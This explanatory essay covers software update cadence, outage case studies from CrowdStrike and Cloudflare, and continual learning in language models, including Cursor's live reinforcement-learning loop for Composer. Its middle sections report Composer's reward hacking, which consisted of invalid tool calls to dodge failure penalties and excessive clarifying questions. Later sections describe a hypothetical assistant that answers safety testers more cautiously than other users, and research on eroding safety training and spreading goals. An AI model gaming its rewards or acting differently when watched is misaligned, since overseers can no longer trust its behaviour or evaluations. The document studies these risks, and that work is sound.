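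The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also challenges the emphasis on coupling. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he studied military accidents that involved software, such as the downing of friendly aircraft by Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 and the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. He argues that flaws in how the armed forces acquired and developed the software explain these accidents better than the complexity and coupling of the systems in operation. In many military programmes, planners fix the requirements years in advance and operators have little say until the system is nearly finished, so problems they could have pointed out early remain in the finished product.

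If Ding is right, slow development can be dangerous too, and more frequent updates based on users' experience might have prevented some of these accidents. But his cases are few and all of them are accidents, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same flaws did no harm. AI companies also differ from the armed forces he describes because they hear from millions of users every day. They have more trouble using this feedback than getting it. OpenAI had heard doubts from its testers before the GPT-4o launch, and Anthropic had received complaints weeks before it found the routing fault. Ding's argument therefore still applies to them, but as a reason to use feedback better rather than to update at a particular pace.

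### When do more updates help?

Both sides of the dispute can be right, depending on three quantities:

expected escaped faults = number of updates × chance of a fault in each × share missed

An escaped fault is one that gets past the tests and reaches users. People who worry about frequent updates point out that each update is another chance for this to happen. Defenders of small updates reply that a small change tends to contain fewer faults and is easier to test, so a smaller share of its faults escape. The figures in the next table are invented and cover one year.

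| | Updates | Chance of a fault in each | Share missed | Expected escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, large updates | 4 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Small updates that are easier to test | 50 | 4% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Small updates with hurried tests | 50 | 4% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Small updates with a fixed risk in each | 50 | 10% | 40% | 2.0 |

In the first three rows, the developer introduces two faults a year, because the small updates together contain the same work as the large ones. The number of faults that escape then depends only on the tests. Frequent updates halve that number if smaller changes are easier to check, but raise it by half if testers have to hurry because another update is due next week.

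The last row covers updates whose risk doesn't shrink in proportion to their size. If the same share of faults is missed as in the first row, small updates are worse than large ones once the chance of a fault in each small update exceeds 4 per cent. This is a concern for changes to a model's weights, because even a short round of post-training can shift behaviour in areas the developer never meant to touch, whereas editing one line of ordinary code usually doesn't affect the rest of the program. System prompts can have a similar problem, as the instruction about answer length did in April 2026. Small updates are therefore probably safer for the software around a model than for the model itself.

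The Faros AI figure can be used in the formula because the chance that a change causes an incident roughly combines the second and third terms. If that chance triples and a team also makes 50 per cent more changes, the team should expect 4.5 times as many incidents.

Escaped faults also differ in how many people they reach and for how long. In the table, 0.8 faults a year escape with large updates. If each reaches all users for ten days, the average user spends 0.8 × 10 = 8 days a year with a faulty product. With hurried small updates, 1.2 faults escape. If each reaches only 5 per cent of users and an automatic rollback ends it after two days, the average user spends 1.2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.12 days a year with a faulty product, far less than with large updates despite the larger number of faults. If the same 1.2 faults reach everyone and last 30 days, the figure is 36 days.

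### Updates that reach everyone at once

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which protect other companies' computers and websites, had learned to release new software in stages. But each also had a faster channel for small updates, and updates sent that way caused their worst recent failures.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program works deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new attack patterns, and computers that loaded it crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed.

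The file required Falcon to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to the combination of the mismatch, the lack of a check to stop the program from reading too far, and the lack of a test for this case. The mismatch had been in the program since February. It did no harm for nearly five months because the tests and the first four files sent to customers accepted any content in the 21st position, so the program never needed to read it. The software that checked new files was written on the assumption that 21 values would be supplied, and it approved the faulty file. CrowdStrike had relied on that software, the March tests and the success of the earlier files.

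Customers could run the newest version of the Falcon program or, as a precaution, stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that this choice didn't cover the pattern files, which went to customers whichever version they ran. Pinning an AI model likewise doesn't protect a company if the developer changes the serving software underneath it. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment for the pattern files and given customers control over when they arrive.

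The CrowdStrike case also shows that withdrawing an update may not undo its effects. Removing the file protected computers that had not yet loaded it but did not fix those that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of these by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update.

On 18 November 2025, visitors to many websites got error pages after Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of sites, automatically sent a faulty file to its entire network. The file lists the features of each visit that a machine learning model uses to tell human visitors from automated ones. A database query produced a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems then distributed it. That day, engineers changed the permissions on the database, and the query began to return duplicate entries. Cloudflare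 normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the limit of 200, and the software that read it failed.

Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, which is normally safer but here made the fault harder to understand. The query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one, so every five minutes the network might receive either a bad file or a good one, and it repeatedly failed and recovered. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff at first suspected an attack, and the suspicion grew when the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence. An automated test had detected the trouble within three minutes of the first errors reaching customers, but engineers took almost three hours to understand it. They then stopped the automatic distribution and restored an earlier file, and most traffic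 recovered within minutes.

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, another instantly deployed change disrupted 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both incidents to the way the company released changes to settings. These reached the network in seconds, whereas new software went first to employees, then to a growing share of customers, and was rolled back automatically if something looked wrong. Cloudflare had released settings quickly so that its defences could keep up with attackers' changing methods, but it concluded that it rarely needed such speed.

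By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended staged release to most of its internal configuration changes. Its software now keeps using the old file if it can't read a new one. Cloudflare reports that one of its systems had more than 50 deployments in one week, each released in waves that began with the least critical customers. The company expects that the change behind the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. Cloudflare is assessing its own repair, but the design supports the case for small, frequent updates because the company still deploys several times a day after giving up instant distribution.

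AI developers can copy this only in part. Staging works if each stage lasts longer than it takes to detect a fault. A crash shows up within minutes, but OpenAI needed three days to recognise sycophancy in a model that everyone was using, and the update had looked good in an earlier small trial. A fault like Anthropic's misrouting would be even harder to detect. In a trial group making 10,000 requests, it would affect about 80 of them, and Claude would recover in some of those cases. To catch such a fault in the first stage, a developer would need either much more sensitive tests or a stage that lasts for weeks. With stages that long, many updates would be in progress at once, and it would again be hard to tell which one was at fault.

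## How short does the loop become when a model is trained on live use?

The updates described so far began when a person decided to change something. Live-use training is mostly automated. Software collects users' reactions to a model, adjusts the weights to get better reactions, and sends the new version to the same users, whose reactions go into the next round. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in March 2026 that it could complete a round in about five hours.

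### What changes when a system keeps learning

A system can learn continually without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes three levels of continual learning, CL1 to CL3, by what changes. It describes a system by its internal state *z*, which can include the conversation so far, stored notes and the weights. The answer to an input *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). Experience changes *z* in a continual learning system. A frozen system keeps the *z* it had at release, so the same question has the same probability of each answer for every user on every day.

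The last column of the table is an addition to their scheme.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1, in context | The text of the current session, which the model reads before each answer | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
| CL2, storage-based | Notes, files or other records outside the model | Across sessions | Delete or correct the record |
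| CL3, parameter-based | The weights or other parameters | Across sessions | Restore an earlier checkpoint |

Every chatbot that uses a user's previous message works at CL1. ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one session to the next, is CL2. Grok Bot, an assistant from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, apparently is too. According to CzechCrunch's *Muskova AI se vrací do hry*, the company claims that a user can demonstrate a task once and the assistant will store it as a routine.

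The loop is shortest at the lower levels. A remark can affect the next answer within seconds, and a saved memory can affect the next session, usually without an evaluation gate. But these changes normally reach only one user. At CL2 and CL3, a developer can either keep a separate version for each user or let everyone's experience change one shared system. A shared system spreads every lesson, right or wrong, to all its users, so it adds structural coupling to time coupling. Cursor's CL3 system is shared.

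Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude ordinary new versions from continual learning because a developer decides to make each one. By that standard, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 doesn't count, although OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings. The distinction is a matter of degree. Feedback from use changed the weights of both GPT-4o and Cursor's model, but Cursor's loop is much faster and needs fewer human decisions.

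### From users' reactions to a new checkpoint

Cursor's model Composer reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. Developers normally train such models in simulated programming environments, whereas live use provides real computers and real people. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to raise its score.

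Cursor had first used live training on Tab, a small model that completes code as the user types. For Composer, each round has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint. One round uses billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
2. Other software turns these responses into rewards. Cassano described them as signs that a user was happy or sad about what the model had produced. He declined to give details of Composer's reward signal.
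3. The training program adjusts all the weights in response to these rewards.
4. Automated tests check the new checkpoint for significant declines. They include CursorBench, the company's own set of programming tasks.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and users' responses to it become the data for the next round.

At full speed, this produces almost five checkpoints a day. Cursor deployed them through Auto, a setting in which the company chooses the model for the user. Someone who started work in the morning could be using a second or third version by the end of the day.

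Cursor has a technical reason for working so fast. Reinforcement learning works best on-policy, meaning the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor reviewed each checkpoint for two weeks while training continued, users would be reacting to a version two weeks older than the one being trained. If it stopped training during the review, it would miss about 67 rounds. A temporal buffer is therefore more disruptive here than in ordinary development, where finished weights can be stored without becoming less useful.

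Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, though the first two are modest. Jackson and colleagues published no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the small differences are. If the rewards depend on the same reactions as the first two measures, the test also shares a weakness with the training, as OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o did. In that case, the model may have become better at getting people to keep its edits without its code improving as much.

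Live training can't replace the earlier stages. In a simulation, developers can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a real user's request normally produces only one. Each live reaction therefore carries less information, and Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress. Bad attempts in live use also waste customers' time, not just computing time. Cassano added that people won't use a poor model long enough to give feedback on it. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulations first. Only the last stage of development runs on a five-hour cycle, and the company can still delay or repeat the stages before it.

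### How Composer exploited its rewards

A model engages in reward hacking when it earns a good score without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how anyone noticed the problem.

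In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff saw the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

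Both habits follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good edit scores 1 point, a bad edit scores −1, and a question or a discarded example scores 0. On a task that the model gets right 30 per cent of the time, an edit scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, which is worse than the 0 for a question or a discarded example. Training makes the higher-scoring response more common, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

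Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users react badly when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. This argument works well for faults that users notice quickly, such as needless questions. As they acknowledge, it depends on a reward that accurately reflects what users want.

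Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit contains a security hole that nobody finds for six months, the user will probably keep the edit, and the training program will reward it. Live training is therefore likely to be better at removing annoyances than at removing faults that cause harm much later.

### A four-day fault

Cursor reports that its fastest pace is one checkpoint every five hours. If it needed four days to notice and reverse a fault in the rewards, it could deploy up to 19 checkpoints in that time, each trained on users' reactions to a checkpoint that already had the fault. In the 30 days that Anthropic needed to correct its misrouted requests, a company working at that pace could deploy up to 144.

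A fault that arises during an update also reaches users in less than five hours. If the developer needs 96 hours to find, understand and correct it, slack is below 5 − 96 = −91 hours. Negative slack isn't unusual in itself, because many ordinary updates have reached users before anybody knew they were faulty. But when a model is trained on live use, the fault develops differently afterwards.

A frozen model's tendency to misbehave stays the same until somebody replaces its weights, though the harm may grow as more people use the model. When a model is trained on live use, that tendency can grow or shrink with every round of training. The next table starts with a fault in 1 per cent of answers and assumes that each round changes this share by a tenth of its current value.

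| Share of faulty answers | At the start | After 1 day (5 checkpoints) | After 4 days (19 checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Live training, reward favours the fault | 1% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Live training, reward penalises the fault | 1% | 0.6% | 0.14% |

The growth rates are invented. Whether a fault becomes more or less common depends on the reward. A good reward can nearly eliminate the fault before engineers would have corrected it by hand, while a bad one can make it six times as common in steps that may each be too small for the tests to detect. An increase in the fault rate from 1 to 1.1 per cent would hardly count as a significant decline in quality, so tests that don't use a fixed reference version could approve all 19 checkpoints.

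The data can also become less informative as the fault spreads. Unhappy users may switch to another model, so their later complaints never enter the training data. Others may learn to phrase their requests to avoid the fault. Either way, user reactions can improve while the model stays the same or gets worse.

Perrow's first criterion for tight coupling is that delay is impossible. This loop doesn't meet it, because Cursor can stop training, leave the current checkpoint in place and look for the fault, much as Cloudflare stopped automatically distributing its faulty file. If Cursor has kept the earlier checkpoints, it also has many substitutes for the current one.

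Restoring one of them could be quick. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer, told Sequoia Capital's podcast that the servers pause for only about 30 seconds to swap the weights. Fireworks had also built storage for full copies of the model and for the smaller differences between versions. He was describing the simulated training, but Cassano said the live loop used the same technology to send new weights to the servers.

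Frequent checkpoints can make the search easier. If engineers have a test that reveals the fault, they can try the middle one of the 19 checkpoints, discard half of the list and repeat. They need at most five tests to find the first bad version. Companies would have less reason to hesitate about going back to the version before it, because they would lose four days of small improvements rather than a version that took months to make.

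A five-hour loop can thus be loosely coupled, but only if somebody notices the fault and the company has kept a good checkpoint. Engineers also have to correct the reward, or the restored model will learn the same habit again. They may need to discard the data from the faulty versions too. Jackson and colleagues describe changes to the rewards but no rollback. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't remove bad code that users have already added to their programs.

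Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten the loop but would eventually have to lengthen it again, because its models were taking on longer tasks. If an agent works for eight hours before its user sees the result, the user's feedback can't be part of a five-hour round. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since the user judges a finished piece of work rather than one edit.

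### Why learning in the weights is difficult

Researchers are trying to extend weight updates to more kinds of learning, but new training can damage what a model has already learned. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so adjusting a weight to improve one skill may harm another, and the new data may contain no examples that would reveal the harm. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. It is well documented in models trained further on one specialised field.

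Sometimes the side effect is a new habit rather than a lost skill. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. In another, training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour made models misbehave more broadly. These effects came from single rounds of training. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible that continual learning will also produce them and give them more chances to build up, but this is an inference from similar cases.

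Cursor can tolerate more forgetting than most model developers. Cassano said that the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor and wants to devote all of the model's capacity to it. If Composer gets worse at translating poetry, hardly any customer will notice. People use a general-purpose model for far more kinds of tasks, so its developer would need to test far more skills after every round.

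SEAL, a 2025 research method by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, lets a model write its own training data and then train on it. Google's Nested Learning instead changes the network's design so that some parts learn quickly and others slowly, which is meant to protect older knowledge as the model learns new things.

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors reported a more radical experiment. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, practice problems in mathematics and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could edit its weights directly, test the result up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw the edit. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model submitted three edits in eight sessions. The best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, another added 4 percentage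 points, and the third made no significant difference.

The gains didn't accumulate, because each session started from the original weights. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edits or made edits that broke them. Nobody had independently repeated the experiment by late November, and the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. The model learned from graded problems rather than from users, so the result is weak evidence about live use.

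Other researchers want to teach models new facts without full retraining. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented elections, disasters and sports results for the years 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already know them. Its method, Synapse, uses a second language model to turn these events into news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers for training. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 reached 79.07 per cent accuracy with Synapse and 53.73 per cent with another method. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 73.67 and 63.32 per cent. But the updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better. The team has not yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

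Learning from deployment also raises practical problems. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the servers that train a model usually can't reach the environments where customers use it. The feedback also tends to come as text, such as an error message, whereas standard reinforcement learning needs a number. Cursor avoids much of the difficulty because its software runs where the programmer works and can record whether an edit stays in the code.

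Storing experience outside the weights is often simpler, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared this approach with updating the weights and found signs that weight updates can improve how agents use stored experience. Future systems may therefore combine CL2 and CL3. An engineer investigating a fault in such a system would have to check both the stored records and the weights, and the fault might come from how the two interact.

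### Who trains on live use in late 2026?

Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that, as of December 2025, no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. He named Cursor's Tab, which the company updated several times a day, as one of the partial solutions to continual learning. Cursor began training Composer this way too in March 2026, and Cassano confirmed that spring that the company was still training on live use.

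It is less clear whether the later Composer 2.5 was trained on live use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, mentions only simulated tasks and further pretraining, but that doesn't rule out live training after release. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August and merged the two companies' model teams. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.

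SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had made a similar-sounding claim about Grok 4.20. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog for Tesla owners, reported that Musk had promised weekly improvements and linked them to a "Rapid Learning Architecture". The website AIgazine, which gives no source, described a weekly cycle of deploying the model, collecting data, learning from it and validating the result. Neither account explains whether users' reactions changed the weights automatically or engineers released a new version every week.

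xAI's developer documentation suggests that at least some versions stayed fixed. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the documentation listed Grok 4.20 models with the suffix 0309, which probably stands for 9 March. This doesn't disprove Musk's claim, because the consumer app could still have changed weekly. But without a technical description or measurements from xAI, the claim is weak evidence of live-use training.

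Data from use contributed to later Grok models, probably within weeks or months rather than hours. SpaceXAI said it had trained Grok 4.5, released in July, alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed about a month later, and CzechCrunch reports that Cursor's technology and data from real use helped with the new versions.

Commercial chatbots can learn from use in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeatedly training chat models that are already in use. The developers take prompts from live conversations, preferring those where the current model's answers score badly or vary widely in quality. They then train the model on these prompts, using a separate model to score its answers, and compare versions in A/B tests. They switched to a different training method because it produced more engagement. That makes commercial sense, but a chatbot can also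 keep people engaged by flattering them.

| Product | What use changes | Time between updates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Weights | Less than a day in 2025 | Good |
| Cursor Composer | Weights | As little as five hours in spring 2026 | Good for spring, unclear for late 2026 |
| Grok 4.20 | Possibly weights | A week | Unconfirmed claim |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Weights, through new versions | About a month | Press reports |
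| ChatGPT | Stored memory, and weights through occasional new versions | From one session to the next for memory, weeks or months for weights | Good for memory and for past use of ratings |

The dated versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's general-purpose models suggest that the weights stay frozen after deployment. Both companies add memory outside the model. This fits the findings of Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a 2026 overview that counts more than 20 startups working on some form of continual learning. It reports that systems that store memories or revise their own instructions are already arriving, while regular weight updates remain harder because companies worry about bad data, privacy, models forgetting what they have learned, and being unable to undo mistakes.

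Some of the technical work is becoming easier to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software that converts users' decisions to accept or reject an agent's work into rewards and returns updated weights. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a similar service that works with any agent using a standard chat interface and loads new weights into the server while it is running. A company with a narrow product, many users and clear feedback could use such tools without building everything itself. It would still need its own tests and a reward that its model can't easily exploit.

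## Can a model that keeps learning be evaluated and rolled back?

A safety evaluation describes a model at the time of the test. If the model keeps learning from its users, the result may stop being true without anyone noticing. Cursor can run automated tests on each checkpoint within its five-hour loop, but a careful safety evaluation takes weeks.

### What the freeze contributes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a language model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means the developer stops changing the weights, so evaluators test the same model that people later use, and their findings stay valid until the next version. This doesn't fully hold when a company tests a near-final checkpoint or changes the software around the model.

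In Perrow's terms, the freeze is a buffer, and probably a largely accidental one. Wilf-Townsend notes that computer scientists had worked for years on models that learn during use, but had not made the method robust enough for large language models. Companies therefore froze their models at least partly because they had no good alternative. Customers want models that remember corrections and keep up with new facts, so companies have a strong incentive to stop freezing models once they can.

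The Oxford account illustrates the consequences with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months it learns ways to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so CodeBot learns to refuse less often. It may even learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of safety testers and answer those more cautiously. Its original test results are now out of date, even though nobody attacked it. In January 2026 the account's author considered continual learning at scale still quite far off for frontier models.

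### When safety training is no longer the last change

Developers usually give a model much of its safety training late in post-training, so little happens afterwards that could undo it. Subramani and Arike call this the last-mover advantage in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Safety training loses this advantage if the model keeps learning from its users afterwards.

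The same argument applies to pretraining data. A developer can leave texts about weapons out of pretraining, but a model that learns during use may come across them later. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the series, an attacker could also feed the model such material one piece at a time. That is harder to detect than a complete dataset that a customer submits for fine-tuning.

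Experiments support the claim that even harmless later training can weaken safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, cite an earlier study in which training on a task did more damage after safety training than before it. They extended this by training two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three tasks in a row, in all six possible orders. The tasks were writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They then gave each model 240 harmful requests and counted how often it complied.

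They also tested a remedy called replay, which mixes old examples into new training. For each task, they added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples. In the version shown here, the model learned from the safe answers and also had to keep its output close to the original model's on the same examples. The figures are averages over the six orders.

| | Mistral: harmful requests obeyed | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests obeyed | Llama: harmless requests refused |
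|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| After three tasks | 68.7% | 2.7% | 33.5% | 4.1% |
| After three tasks with replay | 7.4% | 18.3% | 1.1% | 10.4% |

Replay more than restored the lost safety, but the models became too cautious. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusals rose from 13 to 61.5 per cent. Scores on the three tasks were about the same with and without replay, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both the lost safety and the excessive refusals.

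The order of the tasks also mattered. Llama obeyed 10.4 per cent of harmful requests after training only on the science questions, but an average of 47.7 per cent when it trained on them after the other two tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that training data found harmless once will stay harmless after the model has trained on other data, and in live-use training, users largely determine what that other data is.

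More training on the same data can worsen the damage. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a Llama model trained on harmful examples went from obeying 1.5 per cent of harmful requests to nearly all of them within 20 passes through the data. Four existing defences slowed the decline considerably, but none stopped it. Training on mathematics and code had a similar but milder effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that harmless data reduced safety, and that adding some harmful examples reduced it further.

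These experiments used small models and fixed datasets, whereas live-use training relies on rewards from real users. The experiments show that the loss can happen, but not how fast it would happen in a commercial product.

### Memory can change behaviour too

Freezing the weights does not solve the problem if the system stores memories. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models with frozen weights build records of harmless tasks they had carried out. The models consulted the most relevant records for each new task. All seven then carried out more harmful tasks than before, both on websites and in simulated households.

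GPT-4o, for example, carried out 37 per cent of the harmful web tasks without these records and 51 per cent with them. Longer prompts alone can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues also tested extra instructions of the same length in place of the records. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that the content of the records caused the increase. The records described how to complete tasks but never when to refuse them. Adding records of refusals helped, but as with replay, the models then refused more harmless tasks.

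*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical practice's AI assistant that stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

Counting mistakes over time isn't enough to measure such an effect. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on old emails from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated even without memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse. They therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and asked the assistant the same 40 questions with each copy, without letting it store anything new. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from what it had retrieved.

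In two simulated workplaces, the rate of such violations rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for systems that searched broadly across their whole history, but stayed mostly between 10 and 20 per cent for a system that relied on recent messages. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the history changed the results for some systems but did not remove the trend, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

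### How might goals change?

Losing a habit of refusal is different from acquiring a new goal. Subramani and Arike describe three ways a model's goals might change after release, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A model may generalise from its work in ways the developer did not intend. During post-training, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but customers choose the tasks during use. Subramani and Arike compare such a model to people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. The cases in which narrow training led to broad misbehaviour are indirect evidence that this could happen, but we don't yet know how often ordinary customers' tasks would have this effect.

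An agent may also revise its own objectives. Subramani and Arike expect agents to reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, for instance when being helpful would cause harm. The agent might then come to see its values as special cases of one simpler value, much as some people with ordinary moral intuitions become utilitarians. A continual learner can keep that conclusion and build on it after the session ends, when a model without memory would lose it.

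This argument rests on reasoning, not experiments, and Subramani and Arike acknowledge that several researchers disagree. In *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, they take seriously the possibility that agents will reflect only on strategies, or that good initial training will keep their goals stable. They propose an experiment in which a model learns two conflicting goals in different contexts and then faces a situation that involves both.

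The third route is for a goal to spread between instances, the copies of a model that run at the same time. If instances share a memory or weight updates, a goal that one acquires could reach all the others. The documented cases so far are indirect because they depended on people. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the same persona in other chats. A goal could plausibly spread directly through a shared memory, but Subramani and Arike offer no experiment that demonstrates this.

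### Evaluating a trajectory

If a system keeps changing, evaluators can study how it changes as well as its state at release. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this course of change a behavioural trajectory. They describe a system at any moment by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do), and they list five undesirable changes.

| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
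| Safety behaviour wears away | Long conversations can already weaken a model's safeguards |
| Changing one tendency alters an unrelated one | Narrow training has produced broad misbehaviour |
| One skill grows at the expense of others | Models forget skills after specialised training |
| Training in one skill improves another that nobody meant to improve | Adding computer code to pretraining improved reasoning in ordinary language |
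| Skills decline | Models can become less accurate as a session grows longer |

The fourth change may be risky because a model that becomes better at fixing security flaws may also become better at exploiting them. Most of this evidence comes from single sessions or one-off training, though experiments by Al-Tawaha, Zhao and their colleagues provide some evidence on stored memory.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting the system learn over many sessions in a sandbox before release. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would switch off its learning, test its capabilities and propensities, and then let it continue. Many parallel runs would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how likely each is.

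After release, a monitor would forecast how a particular system will change. Developers could train the monitor on the sandbox runs, each of which shows the system's state at one point, its later experiences and the behaviour that followed. If the monitor predicted that a capability would soon cross a danger threshold, developers could intervene before it did.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a small version of both parts. They traced a trajectory by repeatedly putting questions to saved copies of a memory. They also trained a monitor that checked each question and the retrieved memories before the model answered. It caught 97 per cent of the violations in one simulated workplace and 98 per cent in the other. But judging by its published scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms, and it predicted only the next answer, which is much easier than predicting behaviour months ahead.

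Long forecasts may even be impossible if continual learning is chaotic, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider plausible but don't claim. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast's error starts at 0.1 per cent, doubles every day and becomes unacceptable at 10 per cent. The forecast is then useful for log₂(10 ÷ 0.1), or about 6.6 days. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would add only 3.3 days.

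A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one that never appeared in the sandbox. Testers can't rule out a harmful pattern, however many harmless runs they observe, although a single run can reveal one.

Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Stephanie Chan pointed out in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025 and 2026) that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day (500 models × 1,440 minutes). If testing each version took an hour, 30,000 tests would have to run at once.

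Frequent tests can also become less informative, because if the results feed back into learning, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Chan suggested less demanding checks, such as small classifiers that run during use, or tests of whether behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law equally by day and by night, even after the law has changed. She added that nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they were probably not enough.

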